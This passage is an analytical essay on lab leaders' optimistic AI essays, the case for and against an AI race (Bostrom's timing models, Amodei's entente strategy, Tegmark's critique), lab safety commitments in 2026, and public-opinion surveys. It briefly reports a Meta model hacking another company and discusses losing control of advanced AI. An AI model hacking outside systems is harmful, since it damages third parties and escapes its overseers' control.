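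The fourth move is "implicit indispensability", by which a writer makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither man discusses revenue, market share or investors, and both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the people who build AI. Altman's essay does not mention OpenAI. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's, but there are more, including one in the acknowledgements.

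These few slips don't refute the study. Its larger limits are that it covers only two texts and has no evidence about readers. Barkett acknowledges both, and says that the essays are attempts to establish a shared vision and that other researchers would have to measure whether they succeed. The study can show how Altman and Amodei present themselves, but not whether anyone trusted them more as a result.

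Barkett then argues that the companies' position must help to produce this structure, because rivals with different personalities and attitudes to risk arrived at the same one. A firm that builds a potentially world-changing technology with little regulation needs to explain why it should be in charge, and a hopeful essay about humanity does that. The similarity could also have come from the years Amodei and Altman spent discussing the same ideas at OpenAI, before Amodei left in 2020. Amodei also published second and could have read Altman's essay first. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance.

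Later essays provide a better test than Barkett's pair. If a lab's position compels its leader to write this way, other leaders in similar positions should do the same, and all of them should continue for as long as the position lasts. Zuckerberg's essays only partly fit this prediction. In 2025 he made his company's importance explicit, stating that Meta has "the resources and the expertise" to build superintelligence. His 2026 essay fits better. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in its 6,542 words and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. Altman's essays changed even though OpenAI was among the leading labs throughout. He left the company out in 2024, called it "a superintelligence research company" in 2025, and described its product strategy in 2026.

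Barkett limits the claim to frontier companies that emphasise safety, address policymakers and say that civilisation is at stake, so Meta may not qualify. But Barkett thinks only OpenAI and Anthropic currently meet these criteria, which means the theory is based on the same two companies that provide all the evidence for it.

### Investors, recruits and regulators

A simpler explanation is that lab leaders write these essays to win over people whose support they need. Critics made this point about *The Intelligence Age* on the day it appeared. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus had published a marked-up copy and called the essay a sales pitch. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, asked why Altman had published it then and suggested he might want to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. OpenAI announced the round nine days later.

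Other leaders' statements also coincided with events that mattered to investors. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter came out hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI's "third phase" and IPO-day priorities* links their 2026 note to the day OpenAI filed to go public. Musk told investors about the value of his robots while Tesla's car deliveries were falling.

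Some of these coincidences mean little, because an AI lab is nearly always raising money. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic about six weeks after *Machines of Loving Grace*, but almost any date that year would have fallen near some deal. *The Gentle Singularity* appeared two months after OpenAI announced its $40 billion round, too late to have helped with it. The timing of Meta's letter is less likely to be accidental. The company reports its results on four of roughly 250 working days a year, so a letter published on a random working day would have less than a 2% chance of falling on one of them. Zuckerberg probably chose the day because investors and journalists would be paying attention, though he may still have believed what he wrote.

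There is less evidence about recruits. In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring researchers away from its rivals for a new superintelligence laboratory. The letter's assurance that the company has the money and the will to build superintelligence is more useful to a researcher considering a job there than to someone buying its glasses. But pay could easily have mattered more to those researchers than the letter. The best evidence would be applications or interviews in which new employees say that an essay changed their minds, ideally from people who turned down a better-paid job.

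Zuckerberg's 2026 essay has a much clearer message for regulators. He warns that "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month" could endanger America's lead, and he closes with four policy commitments. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published it days after a Meta model had hacked another company. 404 Media filed its article, *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*, under "AI Lobbying" and described the future he envisions as "primarily good for Meta".

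The general public is another audience. A few weeks before that essay, Meta launched an advertising campaign with the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers", which Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes as an attempt to contrast the company with rivals who spread fear. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter advocating faster technological progress, also read *The Gentle Singularity* as an attempt to persuade in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He thought the essay's title made superintelligence sound manageable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, agreed that Altman was trying to reassure people but thought they had good reason to worry.

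Like Belsunces Gonçalves's concept of deep hype, the simpler account can be stretched to explain anything a lab leader writes. It makes a firmer prediction if it implies that the essays' content should change when lab leaders need support from different people. OpenAI's essays did change in this way. In 2024, when the company was raising money for computing power, Altman emphasised chips and energy. In June 2026, when it was preparing to face public shareholders and closer scrutiny, he and Pachocki wrote about affordable products, human control and shared benefits. Barkett's theory explains this change less well, because OpenAI was still a leading lab with enormous ambitions.

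The simpler account explains Amodei's writing less well. An investor does not need several pages on clinical trials and the sequence of laboratory experiments, and a company hoping to reassure the public would not tell people that AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei trained in biology and probably believes most of what he wrote about it. His warnings might also help Anthropic look like the responsible lab, but they support rules that could restrict its products. Altman and Pachocki took a similar risk when they backed an organisation that could slow their research.

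## Whether promised benefits justify and speed up the race to build AI

Slowing AI down, as Altman and Pachocki think an international organisation should be able to do, looks costly to anyone who believes the lab essays. If AI will soon cure most diseases, then people will die in every year of waiting who could have lived. Lab leaders, investors and officials have built an argument for speed on this thought. Few of them state all of it at once, but put together it runs like this:

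1. Advanced AI will bring enormous benefits, including cures for most diseases.
2. Each year of delay therefore costs lives.
3. Somebody will build it, whatever any one company or country decides.
4. If the wrong people build it first, they may cause a catastrophe or impose a dictatorship.
5. So careful companies and democratic countries should get there first.

The conclusion favours an AI race, in which labs or states compete to build more capable AI first and give up some caution to do so. Supporters would dispute that racing means less caution, because they think a careful developer can be more cautious when it is ahead than when it is behind.

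### Who states each premise

Amodei's forecasts of cures and growth are the most detailed version of the first premise, but governments state it too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Promises this large can make every other goal look secondary. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, describes the reasoning that if AGI can do everything, building it is "the only scientific problem that matters", since AGI will solve the rest.

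Marc Andreessen put the second premise most bluntly when he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Amodei has a personal reason to take it seriously. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat only a few years later, and that he got angry when people accused him of wanting to slow AI down.

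Amodei defended the third premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that people were probably bound to invent it once they had the transistor. If one company declines to build it, he writes, "others will do so nearly as fast". Altman reasoned the same way in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

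The rival to beat in that email was Google. In Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, it is the Chinese Communist Party, which Anthropic expects to use AI to automate repression and break into other countries' computer systems. A dictatorship is a far greater danger than a Google monopoly, but the fourth premise is easy to adapt because almost any lab can name a competitor it trusts less than itself. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related complaint about the third premise, arguing that industry talk makes AI's present course "appear inevitable" and so biases debates about whether to change it.

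The second and third premises are also hard to reconcile when a single lab relies on both. If its rivals would produce the same cures nearly as soon, the lab's stopping would lead to far fewer deaths than the second premise suggests. Even if powerful AI would prevent every death in the world, a lab whose withdrawal delayed it by one month would add about 5 million deaths, compared with 60 million for a year's delay everywhere. The closer its rivals are, the less a lab can justify continuing by pointing to patients waiting for cures. It has to show instead that it would build the technology more safely, or use it more fairly, than its rivals would.

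### How much safety a year's delay must buy

This illustrative calculation uses assumptions that favor speed. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would mean losing 60 million people, or about 0.73% of everyone alive. If the same AI might also kill everybody, each percentage point of that risk would add 82 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save about as many present lives as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.3%.

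The exact reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is lower, because the people AI would have saved during that year benefit only if the launch goes well. It is 0.66 percentage points when the initial risk is 10%, and 0.37 points when it is 50%. If the initial risk is below 0.73%, the delay cannot be justified on these terms, because even removing all the risk would not be enough.

In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. That figure covered more than extinction, but if it had meant extinction alone, a year's delay would be worthwhile by this arithmetic as long as it cut the risk to a little under 24.5%.

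Other assumptions move the threshold up or down:

- If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the required cut in risk falls by half.
- If a disaster would kill half of humanity instead of everyone, the required cut doubles to about 1.5 points.
- If AI would also protect people from other threats, such as engineered plagues, waiting leaves them exposed for longer. An extra 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from such threats adds about 0.1 points to the threshold.
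- If AI would add only a few years to old people's lives, delay costs less than the count of deaths implies, because a catastrophe would take whole lifetimes from the young.
- If researchers waste the extra year, or a more reckless developer takes the lead, the risk may not fall at all.

The last of these matters most, and nobody has good data on it. The threshold of 0.7 points is low enough that a useful year of safety research could plausibly meet it. But the calculation wrongly treats humanity as one decision-maker, and a pause that only some developers observed might make things worse.

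Concern for patients also supports speeding up drug approval, which is separate from the race to build AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval system. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and dose trials. Saving a year in approval would bring new medicines to patients a year sooner without making any AI model harder to control. He wants compulsory testing for AI models themselves, so he does not apply the argument for speed evenly.

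### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used hopes much larger than Amodei's to argue both for caution and for haste. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. It has roughly ten trillion stars. With ten billion people living around each star, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each century of delay forfeits that many lives, each second forfeits more than ten trillion.

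Bostrom argues that this is a case for safety, although it looks like an overwhelming case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled galaxies would flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of reaching them by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years (1% of a billion). Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Bostrom tells them to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning any risk that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

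He also noted in 2003 that the answer changes under a "person-affecting" view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway. These people gain nothing from galaxies that others settle after their deaths, so they have a reason to hurry.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the consequences of that second view. Because 170,000 people already die every day, he compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately then gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400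 years is 42 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the risk limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy. At that level of risk, nearly everybody should expect to die at once, and only the 1,400-year lifespan in the good outcome keeps the average from falling. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot, and his later models allow for this reluctance.

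A choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so Bostrom asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence. In his basic timing model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the much lower rate after it. Safety research reduces the risk of disaster at a steady rate, r. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Before then, waiting a little longer gains more expected years of life than it loses. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the death rates he assumes is after eight months, when the risk is about 18.6%.

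This short delay depends heavily on the value of m₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives the right average of 40 more years of life. But people's actual risk of dying is low for decades and then high. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of humanity, while in the model roughly 200 million people die in the first year. With realistic death rates in the same formula, including a rise as today's population ages, the best delay in this example grows from eight months to nearly ten years. The 97% limit does not change, because it depends only on the average length of life.

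Bostrom's more elaborate models keep the 2.5% rate and add the more persuasive idea that safety researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study. He expects rapid safety progress just after the system can be built, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A race makes that pause difficult. A company with a long lead could stop until its competitors caught up, but Bostrom points out that whichever company leads now is only a few months ahead.

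In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom would reply that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to also cover the view that reducing existential risk comes first, but left it for future work that "might never get done". Readers who see only the 97% figure will not learn that, by the reasoning of Bostrom's 2003 paper, a far smaller risk would justify a very long wait.

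How much risk seems acceptable also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A lab leader who hopes to live for centuries and gives little weight to people not yet born could sincerely choose a launch date that is much too early for everyone else.

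### The entente strategy

Amodei's case for leading depends more on the fourth premise than on the number of deaths. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, which was the carrot. He called this offer "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'", Eisenhower's nuclear-sharing plan. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing.

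In Amodei's plan, the promised abundance is also a way to reward allies. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the original part of the proposal is that the coalition would use AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use the same technology to defeat their censorship.

The nuclear precedent is not very encouraging, since India used a Canadian reactor for its bomb test. Sharing the benefits of AI could be safer. A coalition can sell medicines or let foreigners use a model over the internet without giving them the model, and it can cut off a country that breaks the rules. But a government may not want its hospitals and industries to depend on AI that a foreign coalition can cut off, which would make the offer less attractive than a reactor it could keep.

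By 2026 Amodei and Anthropic were explaining in more detail what the lead was for. In January Amodei wrote that restricting chips would slow autocracies for a few years and give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In May Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It warned that in a neck-and-neck race, labs would release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. In June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added mutual defence, common safety standards and a ban on AI-powered repression among members of the coalition, which he hoped the whole world would eventually join. He compared a country without powerful AI facing one with it to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

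The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the June essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance against outsiders. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay from the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that Amodei asks the wrong question about China. In its view, Americans should worry about whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic, because a government can be cruel at home without threatening anybody abroad. Amodei's answer is that powerful AI would let its owner dominate countries without it, so even a cautious autocracy might become dangerous. But by that reasoning, everybody else has grounds to fear an American lead. He concedes part of this, warning that democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens.

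### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also runs an AI safety research group there, attacked the entente strategy within days of its publication. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) accepts that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. But he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either one finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expects the result to resemble an eternal *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with a machine as Big Brother, more than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

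Tegmark wants countries to pursue the promised benefits by going "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and that help with specific goals, such as discovering drugs, driving cars and teaching children. Under his proposal, governments would approve AI products much as they approve medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to show, with numbers, that AGI was safe before releasing it. He compares this to the rules for jet engines, whose makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to do the same.

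If Tegmark is right, the first premise loses most of its force, because AGI should be compared with very good tools rather than with nothing. Waiting for AGI would then lose only the lives that AGI would save and the tools could not. The weak point in his argument is the boundary between tools and AGI. In 2024 he could point to the protein-folding system AlphaFold, which had just helped to win a Nobel Prize, as an example of a tool. In late 2026, general-purpose models write most of the code at the leading labs and prove major theorems, and experts disagree about how well anyone can control them. A regulator would have to decide whether such a model was a tool, and the company that built it would have a strong incentive to say it was.

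One early reader of *The Hopium Wars* replied that the real disagreement is over which is worse or more likely, losing control of AI or permanent dictatorship. That seems right. Suppose, for illustration, that the two outcomes are equally bad. The entente strategy does harm if racing makes dictatorship ten percentage points less likely but loss of control fifteen points more likely, and it helps if those numbers are swapped. Tegmark and Amodei take both dangers seriously, but neither can measure them reliably.

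The fullest reply from a lab came in Amodei's January 2026 essay. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Even if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down, he argues, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He considers the risk real but denies that advanced AI will inevitably turn against people. He thinks those who argue that it will are mistaking a vague theory about incentives for proof, and that the models his company studies behave in messier and more human ways than the theory predicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally liked the essay, concluded in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had reaffirmed his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Tegmark has since called people who think this way the "Race to superintelligence safely" camp, one of two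 he sees in AI safety.

Figures that Anthropic itself cites weaken its reply. The May paper cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the gap is that wide, and chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks, democracies have some room to slow down without losing. Anthropic answers that Chinese labs stay within several months of American ones anyway, by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American models. It wants governments to stop all this first. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time to be careful, and export controls do not require American labs to do so. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would partly address this, because the government could block a dangerous model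 however far ahead its maker was.

### What the labs decided in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary list of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Amodei said in a 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well." In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

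He had written a month earlier that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. In June Amodei gave a further reason for revising voluntary policies, arguing that a company that commits to safety requirements too early can spend 95% of its compliance effort on rules that hardly matter, while missing the largest risks. That is a good reason to rewrite a list of tests but a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can keep that promise while changing the tests that would trigger a pause.

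The hopeful vision does not explain why Anthropic withdrew the promise, since Amodei expected roughly the same cures in October 2024, when the promise was in force, as he did in January 2026, just before the withdrawal. In the meantime, competition had intensified, AI had started to speed up Anthropic's own research, and the US government had rejected most of the rules that would have bound the company's rivals as well.

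On 29 September 2026, the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls its commitments voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is much weaker than what Amodei asked for in June. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, stresses that Amodei wanted the state to have the power to block a model's release. The accord shows that fierce competitors can accept common obligations when a government convenes them, but none of these obligations limits the speed of AI development, and China is not a party.

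On 18 November a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. Signatories include Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so the list does not show that they agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

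The accusation has a factual basis. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own models. But a company can warn about a technology and race to build it without contradicting itself, if it believes that somebody worse would otherwise win. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show that Anthropic had a lead and refused to use any of it for extra safety work.

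Twelve days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when they can show adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring that ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This position departs sharply from the argument for speed, because it accepts giving up all the additional benefits of superintelligence if necessary.

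Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. Using it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan objected to the measure but not to pacing itself, so Anthropic may now consider pacing less hopeless than Amodei's January essay implied. But a company risks little by proposing a limit that its rivals may never accept, and as of 5 December the labs had not agreed on one.

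### Money, chips and rival states

The hopeful essays came too late to start the race. Altman and Musk were discussing how to beat Google in 2015, nine years before *The Intelligence Age*. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, two years before Amodei proposed that democracies do so as part of an entente.

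The hopes may be older than the essays. Amodei says writing *Machines of Loving Grace* felt like giving form to music that had been "echoing in my head for years". If so, a vision of cured diseases could have influenced him when he helped found Anthropic in 2021. He also wanted the essay to give other people "something we're fighting for", so the vision is also meant to keep them committed to a difficult project, regardless of why it began.

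Money explains much of the race to build AI, even without the promised benefits. Amodei thinks AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses that depend on them could earn about $3 trillion a year, and reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in one year. The need for computing power ties labs even more closely to investors, because better models need more chips and a lab has to sell its current model to pay for the next. Amodei blames this pressure for the failure to regulate AI, which he calls a "glittering prize" that makes it very hard for civilisation "to impose any restraints on it at all". The prize he describes there is economic and military, and he doesn't mention the patients AI might help.

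Chinese labs are pursuing the same frontier with fewer chips, under a government that has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and semiconductors, and they did not need Amodei's essay to persuade them. This suggests that labs in very different political cultures will race when money and national ambition both encourage it. The comparison does not fully rule out idealism as a motive, because some Chinese founders also have large hopes for AGI.

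Hopes for medicine have had a clearer effect on what some researchers built and gave away. DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021 and, by 2022, had published free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which scientists now use to study diseases and design drugs. A company interested only in profit would probably have charged for them. DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, withholding the code for six months while a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, used the system to develop drugs commercially. AlphaFold is also a specialised tool of the kind Tegmark recommends, and biologists could use it without anyone first building AGI.

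## Surveys and experiments on what the public expects

Americans choose curing disease more often than anything else when pollsters ask what they hope AI will do, but they are much less confident than AI lab staff about how soon AI will make major discoveries. Surveys can measure these hopes and expectations, but can't show whether people got them from a novel, a lab leader's essay, the news or their own use of a chatbot. Experiments are better at isolating a cause, because researchers can show some people a story or headline, show others something different, and compare their answers.

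### Anthropic's staff and other Americans

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own employees and to the American public. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The question was only about ability, so someone could answer yes and still expect the discovery to make a drug company rich and leave most patients no better off.

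The two groups differed more in what they expected for their own jobs. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about theirs.

Experience probably explains part of this gap. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Anthropic that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Many people at AI labs write software, which AI agents do well, and they can try new models before the public does. But people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to apply to a lab, and employees who own shares in one have a reason to hope those expectations are right. A researcher could separate these explanations by surveying new recruits before their first day and again a year later, alongside programmers elsewhere who use the same tools. If recruits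 gave the same answers as staff before starting, working at Anthropic would explain very little of the gap.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's employees therefore don't seem more optimistic about how automation affects employment. They expect AI to be more capable, and many of them expect it to put people out of work.

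Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model to estimate US economic growth in 2030. According to the Korean summary, the median result was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for other adults. Respondents did not forecast these rates themselves, and a different model could produce different rates from the same answers. But 5.4% is about twice the usual US growth rate of recent decades, so the public does not appear to dismiss AI's economic effects.

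AI experts and the public disagreed about AI before the best-known lab essays appeared. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, a month before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, and compared them with AI experts in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts were far more enthusiastic, although both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would be too weak. Experts also expect people to adopt some uses of AI faster than the public does. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, experts forecast that 30% of US adults will use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public forecast 20%.

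### Wanting cures and doubting the clinic

Anthropic ran a much larger online survey in November and December 2025. It recruited 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and weighted their answers to match the census. Each person could name three hopes for AI. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and an easier daily life got 23% each. The least popular hope was AI as a therapist and a remedy for loneliness, which is close to what Samantha offers in *Her*. The survey also found that 64% worried people would lose jobs to AI.

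These figures measure what people want. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) covers what they expect. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults what would happen to patients' health if AI were used for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 37% expected better health, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected little difference. The overall result has changed little since Pew first asked in 2022, despite two years of essays about the end of most disease.

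The total held steady, but views changed considerably among the young and the old. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose eight points to 42%. The differences by income were even larger. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better health and 26% expected worse, compared with 25% and 41% among lower-income adults. People who already struggle to see a doctor may suspect that they will get only AI while richer patients also get a doctor, though the survey did not test this explanation.

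Amodei's essay is mostly about discovering new treatments, so the even split does not show what people think of his forecasts. A patient could dread a diagnosis from a chatbot and still gladly take a cancer drug that AI had helped to design. Respondents distinguished between uses. Some 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, though most of those wanted a person to check the result, and 46% wanted AI to have no part in decisions about insurance claims. 60% said they would be uncomfortable with AI helping to diagnose or treat them, twice the share who would be comfortable.

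### What changes with the wording

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random and nobody can volunteer. All five found more negative than positive views, but the size of the gap depended on the question.

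In June 2026, Pew asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 9% were mainly excited, 52% were mainly concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. The gap between 9% and 34% mostly reflects the different questions rather than a change in opinion. Many people who can see both sides will choose "more good than harm" when they have to pick, but would not call themselves excited.

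Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In October 2026, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, and 17% said AI was extremely bad for society, while 2% said it was extremely good. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair conclusion, but it isn't an estimate of how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

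Roser's rule would exclude Anthropic's survey of hopes, because YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers. The survey's nearly 52,000 respondents make random error tiny, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% agreed. Weighting can reduce such errors, and Anthropic's ranking of hopes, with cures well ahead, is probably more reliable than any single percentage in it.

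A question can also lead to a favourable answer by naming only one drawback. Ipsos (2026) found that in every country it surveyed, at least two-thirds of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harm to the environment. Those respondents were not weighing the benefits against lost jobs or a catastrophe.

### Differences between countries

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew published surveys of 37 countries each, within a week of each other, with headlines that seemed to conflict. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from Gallup's work with Microsoft, reported that optimism outweighed concern. In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), described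 pessimism about work and inequality. In 34 of its 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to create them.

A person can like a technology and still expect it to put people out of work. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that, across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. A median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found excitement and nervousness nearly equal worldwide, and often felt by the same people.

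Among Americans, 71% expected fewer jobs, up seven points from two years earlier. Only South Koreans and Australians, at 76%, were more pessimistic. Among Nigerians, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer.

When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Australians were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were, the lowest share in any of the countries. In a survey a year later, people in the two countries were equally sure that AI would destroy jobs. The two surveys asked different questions, but it seems that people who share this expectation can feel very differently about AI. South Koreans may see automation as a way to cope with an ageing workforce, or they may trust their government and employers to limit the harm to workers.

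In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 37% of Spaniards had a positive view of AI and 21% a negative one, while 25% of Britons and Americans were positive and 38–39% negative. Films do not obviously explain these national differences either, since Spaniards have also seen the *Terminator* films. Most of the lab essays also appeared first in English, in the countries where people viewed AI less favorably.

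### Four hopes and four fears in 2019

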